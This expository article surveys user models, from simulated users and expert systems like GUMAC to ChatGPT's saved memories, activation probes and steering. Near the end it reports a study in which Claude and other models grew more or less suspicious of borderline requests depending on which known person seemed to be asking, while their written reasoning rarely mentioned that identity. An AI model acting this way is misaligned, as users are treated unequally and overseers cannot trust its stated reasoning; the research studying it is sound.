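A newer model, GPT-5.2, spread its clicks a little more widely but was no better at matching people's choices. Kuric and colleagues argue that future models won't solve the problem either, but results from two models made by one company can't establish that, and stronger models have appeared since. They work for a company that runs a platform for testing designs with real people, so they have an interest in the result.

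Simulated users can also make an AI system look better than it is. Developers often test customer-service agents in conversations with a language model that plays the customer. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start, put up with the agent's errors and never became really frustrated. However, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones.

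Researchers are developing ways to measure these differences. One measure in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares how much of the information needed for a task comes from the user. If *s* is the share that simulated users supply and *r* is the share that real users supply, the measure is:

[*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)]

A result of 1 means the shares are equal. If real customers supply half of the information and simulated ones supply four-fifths, the result is 4, which would be a sign to a developer that the simulated customers are too forthcoming.

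For now, simulated users seem most useful for preparing a study with real people. Researchers who tried *UXAgent* (2025), a system that simulates participants in usability tests, found its data "not like real humans" because it was too detailed. They still found it "very helpful" for improving their study designs. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), which uses simulated users to forecast how demanding people will find a task, also concludes that simulation can't yet fully replace human participants.

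### A model in the designer's hands

Like user models, these models are all about people, but they belong to designers and researchers. In Smith and Collins's table, this work would fall under cognitive engineering.

The same information can go into a design-time model or a user model. Castelo and colleagues built their personas from records of real visitors, then used them to predict how visitors as a group would respond to a new design. If a shop used a returning visitor's record to show that person cheaper products, the record would be a user model. Similarly, a researcher can use production rules for solving equations to predict how students in general will do, and a tutor can use the same rules for model tracing.

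GOMS is also close to a mental model, because it describes what a user knows. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* separates three kinds of knowledge: memorised sequences of actions, methods with ways of choosing between them, and mental models. It places the keystroke-level model in the first group and GOMS in the second. Neither model includes a theory of how the software works.

Suppose the word that a POET user wants to replace appears twice on the same line. The GOMS description contains the whole method, including typing the new word before the old one, but it doesn't indicate which occurrence POET will change. To predict that, the user needs a mental model of how POET searches a line. A designer could therefore have an excellent GOMS model of an editor's users without knowing what they believe about the editor.

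The 1994 paper *Relationship between user models in HCI and AI* argues that the two fields can help each other, although their models differ in purpose. Human-computer interaction has techniques for finding out what users need and for evaluating whether a user model in an AI system helps. Artificial intelligence has better methods of representing knowledge, which designers could use when they do want to build a user model into an interface.

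The difference in purpose also affects how accurately a model must describe any one person. A keystroke-level prediction can help a designer choose between two editors even if no individual user takes exactly the predicted time. An algebra tutoring program needs information about the individual student, because average performance doesn't show which problem that student should try next.

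## User models in expert systems

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It asked about the patient, applied its rules to the answers and recommended antibiotics. If a doctor responded to a question by typing "WHY?", MYCIN displayed the rule that would use the answer.

Researchers who wrote about expert systems used "user model" to mean two things. Some meant a program's built-in knowledge of how people reason about a subject. Others meant a record of the person consulting the program, which affected how it explained its advice. A program can have either without the other, and the original MYCIN had only the built-in knowledge.

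### Whose reasoning?

MYCIN used a specialist's reasoning. Under one of its rules, which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* quotes, an infection may be fungal if the patient lives in California's San Joaquin Valley. The doctor using it might have known this, doubted it or never thought of it. MYCIN had no information about what the doctor knew or believed, so it showed the same rule to every doctor who asked.

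William Clancey, a computer scientist, built a tutor called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. It worked backwards from a student's actions to the rules that could explain them. If a student asks where the patient lives, she may be using the rule that links the valley to a fungal infection, so GUIDON has some evidence that she is considering that diagnosis. If she reaches a diagnosis without asking, she may not know the rule, or she may know it but not have applied it to this patient. GUIDON's account of her reasoning was a student model, but the rules it compared her with still came from specialists.

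Using those rules for teaching exposed gaps in them. MYCIN contained nothing about how living in the valley leads to an infection. The rule also checks for an infection before considering its type. This is a sensible diagnostic strategy, but MYCIN couldn't explain it because it existed only in the order of the conditions. Clancey's next program, NEOMYCIN, stored strategy separately from medical facts and could use that strategy to explain what it was doing. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes NEOMYCIN as an attempt to mimic human problem-solving, and warns that its explanations may have been too detailed for users.

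NEOMYCIN's diagnostic strategy was not a user model, because it imitated the reasoning of a skilled diagnostician. A student consulting the program might reason quite differently, and the strategy would stay the same if she changed her mind about a case. If the strategy missed a disease, the mistake would be about medicine rather than about her.

One explanation facility for NEOMYCIN had a very small user model. According to Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, it rated the user's expertise with a number. Unlike NEOMYCIN's elaborate simulation of diagnosis, that number described the user.

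Kass and Finin were less careful about PROUST, a program that finds mistakes in beginners' code. They wrote that its knowledge of correct solutions and its library of likely mistakes together form the user model. Programmers entered both before any student used PROUST, so they can't be about a particular student. PROUST has a user model only once it has matched a student's code to a mistake in the library and uses the match to help that student.

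*Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, by contrast, is too restrictive. It argues that equations tracking which topics a student gets right are not models of the student, because they contain nothing like knowledge or reasoning. That would exclude the algebra tutor's figure of 37 per cent, even though the tutor uses it to choose the student's next problem.

Clancey argued in 1981 that the user of an expert system needs a mental model of its rules. An explanation can therefore involve three models: the specialist's knowledge in the program, the user's understanding of the program, and the program's record of the user. The program draws on the specialist's knowledge to improve the user's understanding, and may use its record of the user to help decide what to include in the explanation.

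### The case for individual user models

When researchers asked doctors to rank 15 abilities that a diagnostic program might have, the doctors put explaining its decisions first and never making an incorrect diagnosis fourteenth. But most early programs explained their decisions by paraphrasing their rules, regardless of who was asking.

In *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983), the creator of GRUNDY had argued that a model of the typical user isn't enough when users vary widely. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, applied this idea to explanation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

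1. To explain something is to say it with the intention that the listener will understand.
2. A good explanation is one that is likely to succeed. It has to serve the listener's goals and use terms and steps the listener can follow. If it is meant to persuade, it should also start from things the listener accepts.
3. Whether an explanation is good therefore depends on the listener's goals, knowledge and beliefs.
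4. If all of a program's users are alike in these respects, its designers can build in the same assumptions for everyone. In fields such as investment advice, users differ a lot.
5. To give good explanations to all of those users, a program needs a model of each one.

A good explanation depends on the listener's goals. Kass and Finin retell the story of the bank robber Willy Sutton, whom a priest asked why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. An investment program could make the same mistake in answering "Why stocks?" if it has no information about whether the user is comparing stocks with bonds or with a savings account.

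*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* cites Lamberti and Wallace (1990) as evidence that the effect of an expert system's explanations can depend on the user's skill.

The last step in Kass and Finin's argument is the weakest, because they show that a user model would be useful but not that it is necessary. A program needs some information about the listener to explain things well, but it may not need that information before it starts. It could offer a short explanation with a longer one available, or give its best guess and wait for questions.

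### Two investors

Kass and Finin also had to show that a program could acquire these models. Asking users what they know is slow and unreliable, so their program, GUMAC, "eavesdropped" on the user's conversation with an investment adviser. They developed its rules by studying calls to a Philadelphia radio show about personal finance.

| What the user does | What GUMAC infers |
|---|---|
| Mentions owning a Treasury bill (a short-term loan to the US government) at 7½ per cent interest | The user knows about Treasury bills and interest rates |
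| Includes a wife's salary when asked for yearly income | The user believes her salary is relevant |
| Leaves out something the adviser needs | The user doesn't see the need for it, or can't provide it |
| Mentions savings accounts, checking accounts and certificates of deposit | The user knows the broader category, bank securities |

These inferences are defaults, which GUMAC keeps unless evidence contradicts them. It can also record beliefs that the adviser doesn't share. For example, if the adviser asks about income and the user mentions property tax, GUMAC records that the user thinks property tax is needed to work out income.

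In Kass and Finin's main example, two men each want to invest $10,000 from a savings account. Their finances are identical, so the expert system recommends growth stocks to both. To choose an investment, it first works out how much risk the user can accept, how much income he needs from his investments and how easily he must be able to turn them into cash.

When the adviser asks the experienced investor for his yearly income, he gives his own salary, his wife's and the return on their investments. GUMAC records that he knows what yearly income consists of. From this and similar answers, it also infers that he knows how to work out how much income he needs and how much risk he can accept. The novice gives only his own salary. The adviser has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and what she earns, and GUMAC records that he doesn't know these things are relevant.

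Suppose both men now ask why they should buy growth stocks. For the experienced investor, the program explains only the final choice. He can accept high risk, which rules out debt securities, and real estate isn't doing well, so stocks with a high potential return are a good option. GUMAC has no record that he knows the term "debt securities", so the explanation gives bank securities and Treasury bills as examples.

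For the novice, the program starts with much more basic points. It explains that he has few financial obligations, which it defines as things he will need to pay for. His family's income more than covers them, so his investments don't need to produce regular payments. Kass and Finin suggest giving him the rest of the explanation in pieces and checking that he has understood each one.

The explanations can differ in kind as well as length. Kass and Finin describe research by Cécile Paris, who compared encyclopedias for children with those for adults. Descriptions for novices tended to explain how something works, while those for knowledgeable readers tended to cover its parts and properties. Paris used this difference in TAILOR, a program that described objects. For example, such a program might tell a novice how a microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and tell an engineer what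 its components are.

Kass and Finin only demonstrated their method. They invented the two investors, translated the users' sentences into GUMAC's notation by hand, and wrote the tailored explanations themselves because GUMAC had no component for generating them. They also acknowledged that nobody had an objective way to determine which of two explanations was better.

Their example has two problems that real users might have exposed. The adviser asked, "What is your yearly income?" An experienced investor who took "your" literally would give only his own salary, and GUMAC would treat him as a novice.

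The other problem affects users whom GUMAC correctly identifies as experienced. The program doesn't explain how it determined the acceptable level of risk because it infers that the investor already knows. He may well know how investors usually assess risk, but this program might do it differently. If so, the explanation omits the details that would have corrected his mental model of the program. Someone who wants to check the advice may need those details more than a novice does.

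### How much is worth modelling?

Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought her colleagues too readily assumed that more user modelling is always better. In *Realism about user modelling* (1989), she imagined programs that understood language far better than any that existed, and concluded that even these would soon reach the limits of what they could learn about a user.

One of her examples is a program that calculates social security benefits for an 89-year-old disabled widow. A clerk types in the widow's answers, so there are two people the program could model. The clerk writes that she gets a pension of 17 pounds and 3 pence, and sometimes 2 pounds from a priest's poor box. The program might infer that she is honest, since she mentions the 3 pence and the gifts, and perhaps that she is Catholic. But she may just like being exact, and other churches also have priests.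 The clerk also "imagines" that she should get a "lavish" benefit, which might mean he is hostile to her.

Sparck Jones separated decision properties, which the program needs to do its main job, from everything else about a person. For example, a widow's age and disability affect her benefit, so the program needs them. Her religion, which doesn't affect the benefit, might help the program to suggest that she talk to her priest if the benefit is low, but this information is hard to confirm and of little use. Sparck Jones thought that user modelling had succeeded in tutoring partly because what a tutor needs to know about a student is so well defined.

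Wrong guesses about a user can also make a program's replies worse. Suppose someone asks a travel program for a train to Istanbul, "but not on Sunday". If the program infers that the customer is religious, it might apologise that the only train is a "so-called Fun Special" that runs on Sundays. The customer may simply be busy that day. It is safer to say that the only train runs on Sundays and let the customer decide.

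Sparck Jones (1991), in *Tailoring output to the user*, went further and called strong personalisation a misconceived aim. She argued that, beyond the decision properties, "the user is his inputs", so a program should respond to what people say and how they say it without trying to infer more about them.

To support this, she compared tailored replies with neutral ones. In one example, a man with a faulty freezer reports that the thermostat is fine. Only the thermometer shows whether this freezer's thermostat is working, so he may have checked the wrong part. A program that assumes he did might ask, "But did you look at the thermometer?", which is mildly insulting if he had looked. "What is the state of the thermometer?" gets the same information without assuming anything about him.

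The neutral question seems better, but Sparck Jones invented all of these conversations, and a neutral reply isn't always as good. She admits that her neutral reply about watering plants is "slightly plonking" because it has to cover every reason the user might have for asking.

Sparck Jones disagrees with Kass and Finin less than it first appears. She allowed a program to track how much users know about the subject, as long as it relied on what they had said. GUMAC's record that an investor knows about Treasury bills, because he mentioned owning one, would meet that condition. Her objections apply more to long chains of inference, such as the one from a list of salaries to an understanding of investment risk.

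In 1990 James Hollan argued for investing in models of the task and the domain instead of models of the user. The freezer example shows the appeal of this, because the program's model of how the freezer works lets it ask a good question and helps every customer. But a task model can't determine whether an investment adviser should define "debt securities" for a particular person. GUMAC also depended on a domain model, because it could only record that users knew concepts already in the adviser's knowledge base. It therefore makes sense to build the domain model first, and to add a user model if people still need different explanations.

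### "Huh?"

Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models*, agreed that a program can't count on having an accurate user model, but they still wanted to use whatever information it had. To compensate for errors, they let users object when an explanation didn't work.

Moore and Paris studied how people give advice and concluded that human experts don't begin with detailed, correct models of the people they advise. Experts manage without them because those people ask questions or show that they are lost. In one conversation, a teacher suggests a way for a student to write a calculator program, and the student confuses two sets of numbers. The teacher clears this up and continues, but the student can only say "Oh... uh... uh...", so the teacher offers another method.

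Moore and Paris demonstrated their approach with a program that recommends improvements to code written in LISP. Its user model starts with basic concepts that the program assumes every user knows, then adds those connected with the commands in the user's own code. The model can be wrong if the user has misused a command or, like the algebra student, copied from a friend.

In their example, the program recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF, and the user asks why. The program answers that SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable", while SETQ works only with simple variables. It has no record that the user knows what a generalized variable is, but it uses the term anyway and records the assumption that the user knows it.

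When the user types "Huh?", the program checks its notes for assumptions that may have been wrong and explains generalized variables, starting from simple variables, which the user's code suggests are familiar. When the user types "Huh?" again, it gives two examples based on commands the user has already used. The user model is incomplete, but it still helps the program choose a better explanation.

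The program also scores possible explanations to choose between them. For each one, it counts the assumptions it would have to make about the user and the familiar concepts it would mention. It divides each count by the highest count among the options, then multiplies the result by a weight. Suppose the weights are −0.9 for assumptions and 0.5 for familiar concepts. An analogy that mentions one familiar concept and needs no assumptions scores 0.5. An explanation that mentions one familiar concept but needs one assumption scores −0.4 (0.5 − 0.9), so the program chooses the analogy. Three other factors, including length, affect the score, and Moore and Paris set all the weights by hand.

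This answers much of Sparck Jones's concern about weak evidence, since after a wrong guess the user only has to ask another question. It also weakens Kass and Finin's claim that individual user models are necessary, because a program with almost no information about someone can still produce a good explanation in a few attempts.

But users have to notice that they haven't understood, and someone who has misread an explanation may be satisfied with it. The program could make this worse by recording that the user knows a concept because it explained the concept and the user asked nothing further. Moore and Paris's user model is also an overlay, so it can't record what the user has misunderstood.

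### Tests on people

LISP-CRITIC, a program that suggests improvements to LISP code, built models of people who were learning the language. *A User Modelling Approach for Computer-Based Critiquing* (Mastaglio, 1990) compared these models with questionnaires in which the learners assessed their own knowledge, and found a favourable correlation.

This is better evidence than an invented conversation, although it depends on how well the learners judged themselves. It also tests only whether the user models were accurate, and a program could correctly identify which concepts someone understands but still explain the others badly.

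An experiment by Berry and Broadbent (1987), summarised in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, tested the effect of explanations. Participants had to work out which factory was polluting a river while a computer recommended tests. Those who could ask why it recommended a test kept performing better in later trials without the computer's help. This gives some support to Moore and Paris's proposal to let people ask questions. However, people rather than the computer had written the explanations, and the experiment didn't test whether tailoring them to individuals would help.

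Researchers could test Kass and Finin's claim directly by giving some novices the explanation meant for novices and others the one meant for experienced investors. They could then ask both groups what the program would recommend to a man with three children and large debts. If the tailored explanation works better, the novices who received it should predict the recommendation more accurately.

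## User models in large language models and chat assistants

GUMAC kept its inferences about an investor as a list of statements, so a programmer could read it to see why a novice was getting a longer explanation. Some chat assistants keep a similar list for each user, but they can also adapt to facts about a user that aren't on any list.

*From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) gives an example in Portuguese, where many adjectives change with the gender of the person they describe. ChatGPT used a masculine form for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to a feminine one. It didn't need a saved record of the user, because the dress was mentioned in the conversation.

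The saved list is a user profile. People can read their profile and delete entries from it. The switch to feminine forms may have come from an implicit user model in the network's activations. Researchers disagree about what would show that a network has such a model.

### Saved memories

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users. Eighty regular users had requested their own data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it for research. Sixty-five of them had at least one saved memory.

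Users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, but it can also save details without a request. Dash and colleagues found that only 84 of the memories they studied, or 4 per cent, followed a request. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some that were worded differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

About half of the memories (52 per cent) described the user's mental life, including feelings, wishes and beliefs. One recorded a fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions". Personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names, appeared in 28 per cent. Another 7 per cent fell into a separate legal category for especially sensitive matters such as health and religion, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. These percentages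 are rough because a language model labelled the memories, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human annotators about personal data 74 per cent of the time.

Dash and colleagues also found that 84 per cent of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. A memory can be grounded in this way and still be wrong about the user. If a man asks about his brother's diabetes but writes "I" to keep things simple, the memory "has diabetes" will match the chat even though he doesn't have the disease.

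A saved memory may also have no effect, because the system may never retrieve it, or may retrieve it and give the same answer anyway, as Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. They use "user model" only for the information that a system uses in a decision, whatever form it takes. By that definition, "is a vegetarian" becomes part of the user model only when the assistant uses it, for example to choose a restaurant. This is consistent with the definition used for tutors and recommenders.

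Some systems compress a user's history into numbers instead of storing it as sentences, and feed these numbers to the language model with each request. One system that Li and colleagues describe turns 50 of a user's past actions into 16 lists of numbers. The system stores these lists for that user, as it would a saved memory, but the user couldn't make sense of them. Keeping information about a user in a separate store therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it.

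Keeping the store private doesn't fully protect its contents either. If an agent keeps booking vegetarian restaurants for someone when nobody has specified a diet, the people it deals with can guess that person's diet. Li and colleagues showed that outsiders could infer a lot about users from an agent's ordinary choices, without seeing any of its records.

### Probes

Researchers can look for an implicit user model only in the network's activations, which are thousands of numbers at every layer. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict some property from those numbers.

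To build a probe for education, a researcher collects conversations whose users have a known level of education. The researcher runs each conversation through the language model and records the activations at one point, such as the end of the user's last message. The probe multiplies each activation (*h*) by a weight (*w*) and adds up the results, plus a constant (*b*):

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

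A positive score might mean "went to university" and a negative one "left after school". Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the known labels as often as possible.

In a network with only two activations, a probe might have weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A conversation with activations of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 1.4, so the probe outputs "university". One with activations of 0.1 and 0.8 scores −0.6, so it outputs "school". The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that weren't used to train it. The language model doesn't change during training or testing, and it doesn't use the probe.

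In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta chat model now several generations old, to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew, so they had language models play the users. The probes were correct 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

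They then built a dashboard that showed users the probes' readings during a chat. Users could also change a reading, for instance from low to high socioeconomic status, and the system altered the activations to match.

Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the dashboard, report that people in an early user study were extremely interested in it. Many hadn't realised that a chatbot might have a model of them, and some came to trust the chatbot less. Participants enjoyed testing the system and found their own examples of bias, though five felt some discomfort. One participant said that if the user model had always been there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

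### What the words give away

The dashboard is useful only if the probes detect something about the user. In their lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether a probe might instead be responding to the user's words. For example, a probe predicts that a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" is wealthy, but it could simply be detecting "Rolls-Royce".

To check, Viégas and Wattenberg compared two sentences, "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car". They repeated this with a list of other brands, starting with Kia. If the probe responds only to the brand, its prediction should rise with the price of the car in both sentences. If it reads something about the user, the friend's car should matter much less. They concluded that the probe does read something about the user.

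This is a clever test because both sentences contain the same expensive word. But it covers only one characteristic and one kind of evidence, and it doesn't show how much of the 94 to 98 per cent comes from words alone.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured that directly. He trained a classifier on the same role-played conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no access to a language model. Garg calls the classifier's accuracy the floor, because a probe has to beat it before the probe's score is evidence that the language model has inferred anything.

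| | Chance | Words alone | Probe for reading | Probe for editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Chen and colleagues had trained two probes for each characteristic, a reading probe for displaying it and an editing probe for changing it. The reading probes did about as well as the word counts, and all the differences were within the margin of error. The editing probes did slightly worse than the word counts.

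Garg got almost the same result using only the user's side of each conversation, so the clues were in what the role-played user wrote. When he trained the word classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent. The classifier had evidently learned, in part, how GPT-3.5 writes when it imitates a particular kind of user, such as a teenager.

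At least one probe passes this comparison. Other researchers had trained it on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean. It was right 97 per cent of the time. Garg's word classifier, trained and tested the same way, was right 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The wording here doesn't show which statements are true, so the probe must be detecting something that the network adds.

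A word classifier identified user characteristics with 98 per cent accuracy, so a probe could improve on it by at most 2 percentage points. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. To find out from accuracy alone, researchers would need conversations whose wording reveals the user's characteristics less plainly.

### Changing the activations

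Even a probe that easily outperformed word counts wouldn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test this with an intervention, a researcher changes the activations but not the conversation, then checks whether the output changes in the expected way. Since the words stay the same, they can't explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues also edited a chatbot's model of its user. In an example from the lecture, a user in Boston asked how to get to Hawaii. With the user's socioeconomic status set to "middle", the chatbot replied that plenty of airlines offered direct or connecting flights. With it set to "low", the chatbot said that there were no direct flights from Boston. The edit changed a factual claim as well as the tone of the reply.

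Garg's criticism concerns what a probe's accuracy can show, and he says his method doesn't test whether a network uses the information. The steering results therefore still support the claim that something in Llama-2-Chat's activations, along the direction the probes found, affects its advice.

It is less clear that this direction represents the user. It came from role-played conversations, in which the characters with low incomes presumably talked about money more, so pushing the activations that way might make the network write about cheap travel no matter who was going. A researcher could check by making the same edit and asking about a trip for a rich uncle. If the network suggested worse flights for him too, the edit would be changing the subject of the conversation more than the network's representation of the user.

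Another worry about adding something to a network's activations is that the network might never have reached the resulting state by itself. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried removing something instead. They wrote pairs of conversations that ended in the same request for five films. In one conversation, the user gave hints about who they were, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or asking about playground games, and in the other, neutral remarks replaced the hints. Hints that suggested a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five language models tested, while hints that suggested a white user changed none of them.

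Yan and colleagues subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the version with hints. The larger this difference was, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. They then averaged the differences to get a direction, *v*, and removed it while the network was answering:

new *h* = *h* − α(*v* · *h*)*v*

Here *v* · *h* is the amount of *v* in the activations, and α is the strength of the edit. When α is 1, the edit removes exactly that amount.

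In one set of conversations with Qwen3-8B, removing the direction for race cut the share of recommended films associated with the hinted race by about 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Telling a model to ignore demographics usually worked less well, and with Mistral-7B it sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

The 13-point figure comes from the strongest edit, though, with α at 5. This edit leaves −4 times the original signal (1 − 5), so it pushes the network in the opposite direction instead of just deleting the signal. But the effect grew steadily with α, which suggests that weaker edits did something similar on a smaller scale.

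The edits were also not very precise. With Qwen, removing the direction for race in conversations that also hinted at age reduced both race-related and age-related films. With Mistral, however, removing the direction for gender reduced gender-related films by 17 points without changing race-related ones.

Yan and colleagues don't claim that the network first infers who the user is and then chooses films to match. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, the network might suggest a film about Black history because of the topic alone. It would then be adapting to the conversation without a model of the user. The Rolls-Royce test could help distinguish these explanations, because a user who mentions a neighbour's Kwanzaa party raises the same topic but gives much weaker evidence about themselves.

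### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to wear to a friend's wedding without mentioning her gender, and a dashboard shows her what a probe reads from the chatbot's activations.

| The chatbot recommends | The probe reads | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Men's suits | Male | The user model |
| Men's suits | Female | The user model and the reading |
| Dresses | Male | The reading |

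The user model is wrong if it doesn't match the woman, and the reading is wrong if it doesn't match what the network is using to answer her. In the second row, the reading happens to be true of her, so a researcher who checked probes only against users' real characteristics would count it as a success. She would see the correct gender on the dashboard and not know why she was getting advice about cufflinks.

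Like the reading in the first row, an elicited account of a mental model can be accurate even when the belief it reports is false.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, proposed a way to check a reading of a model's representation of a user against the model's answers. They ask a question whose answer depends on the user's characteristics and see what the answer implies about the user. If someone asks where to renew a driver's licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it is treating that person as living in Japan. Choi and colleagues call this the model's revealed belief.

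They set two tests for a method of reading user models. The reading should match the revealed belief, and editing the activations to change the reading should also change the revealed belief. The second test is stricter. In their experiments, activations from a single middle layer were often enough for an accurate reading, but reliable editing required all the layers.

Researchers trained a single decoder instead of a separate probe for each user characteristic. The decoder is a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about the user in words. On real conversations between people and chatbots, its answers matched the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the chatbot model to guess. The decoder's answers matched the chatbot model's revealed belief about gender 73 per cent of the time. This is what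 we would expect if the decoder reads the chatbot model's user model and that user model is often wrong.

Revealed beliefs are hard to measure because a badly chosen question can itself produce the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. They found only two requests that worked reasonably well, one for a Wikipedia-style biography box and one for an obituary, and those worked only for gender. They found none that worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

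### A vector trained on the network's own answers

Chen and colleagues trained their probes to predict the characteristics of the role-played users. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes to predict the language model's own answers to questions about the user. For each conversation, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes, including gender, income, education, trust in AI and emotional state, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They varied the wording and the order of the options because both can affect the answers.

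The next step uses two copies of the same language model. The first copy reads the conversation. The second never sees it and gets only a question, such as one about the user's income. A small set of trained weights, **A**, compresses the first copy's activations into a short list of numbers, the user vector. Another set, **B**, adds that vector to the second copy's activations:

*v* = **A***h*₁

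new *h*₂ = *h*₂ + **B***v*

Training adjusts only **A** and **B**, to bring the second copy's answers as close as possible to the recorded ones. The second copy can't get any information about this user from the conversation, so whatever it gets right must come from the user vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 activations. Probes predicted the recorded answers from it nearly as well as from the full activations.

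Holmov and colleagues edited the user model by finding the difference between the average vector for users the model had labelled male and the average for those it had labelled female. They added this difference to the activations and asked the model about gender again. Across all attributes, such edits switched 78 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Edits of the same size made from the raw activations switched 21 per cent, and random ones 13 per cent. The advantage over raw activations was smaller in two other models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

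Part of this advantage was built in, because training had shaped the user vector to control answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers measured success with multiple-choice questions. They also give examples in which an edit changed a film recommendation or the hero of a story. These are closer to what matters in a real chat, but they are only examples.

When Holmov and colleagues edited one attribute, the answers about the other 12 also changed 37 per cent of the time on average. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since income and education go together in real life. But a woman who used a dashboard to correct the chatbot's record of her gender might also change how it treats her income or politics, without any sign that this had happened.

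Holmov and colleagues then compared their method with probes trained on stated clues. To train these probes, they put a sentence about the user before an ordinary request. They tested the probes on similar messages and on natural conversations. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Probe trained on | Tested on stated clues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
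| Stated clues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| The model's answers about natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The first probe is nearly perfect on artificial conversations, but its accuracy drops on real chats. Some of the drop may come from a change in what counts as the right answer, which is the clue in the first column and whatever the model itself had said about the user in the second. Still, the drop is another reason to doubt probes that do very well on artificial conversations, as the ones behind the dashboard did.

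The average of all the user vectors gives some idea of what these models assume about a user by default. For all three models, the probes classified this average as a European man with a middle income and no interest in politics, though without much confidence in any of these traits. Holmov and colleagues think the default probably reflects the conversations they used. They also found that what a model infers about a user's intentions affects how often it refuses requests.

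Their method finds only what they ask about. If a network adapts to whether someone is a parent, but no question mentions children, the user vector need not include that information. A model's answer to a direct question about a user may also differ from the information it uses when it gives advice. Choi and colleagues' decoder could sometimes recover information about a user that the model's own guesses had missed.

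### Users the model recognises

All of this work on activations used fairly small models whose internals researchers can inspect. Outside researchers usually have to study the most capable commercial systems by changing the information they give the system about the user and comparing the outputs.

In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *User awareness in frontier models*, another project involving Transluce. Claude Code gives the language model the user's account email address and can keep memory files about the user. Zhong and colleagues filled in these details for 280 identities, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and ordinary people. The tasks had nothing to do with who was asking. For example, the model had to say what it would do in a dilemma and how confident it was that it would do it.

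When the user appeared to be a prominent figure in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident on average and graded answers slightly more harshly. These effects were small, but some individuals produced much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident and 7 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they appeared to come from the linguist Emily Bender.

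An employer's name explains some of this, because invented people at the same organisations had a similar but weaker effect. The rest must come from what the model learned in training about particular people. The memory file gave only a name, an email address and a professional background, so reading it would not explain why Claude should be warier of one researcher than another.

The requests came from the researchers' software, not from these famous people, so the user model was wrong about the user every time, but it still changed the output.

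Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 24 models from six families. In 22 of them, Askell's name lowered confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But when they tested the full list of identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell came 45th.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text rarely showed signs of a user model in the main experiment. Fewer than 1 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned who the user was. Older models mentioned this more often, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing so in 30 per cent of cases. In Opus 4.7, the figure was below 2 per cent, although the user's identity still affected its answers.

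## When one model is about the other

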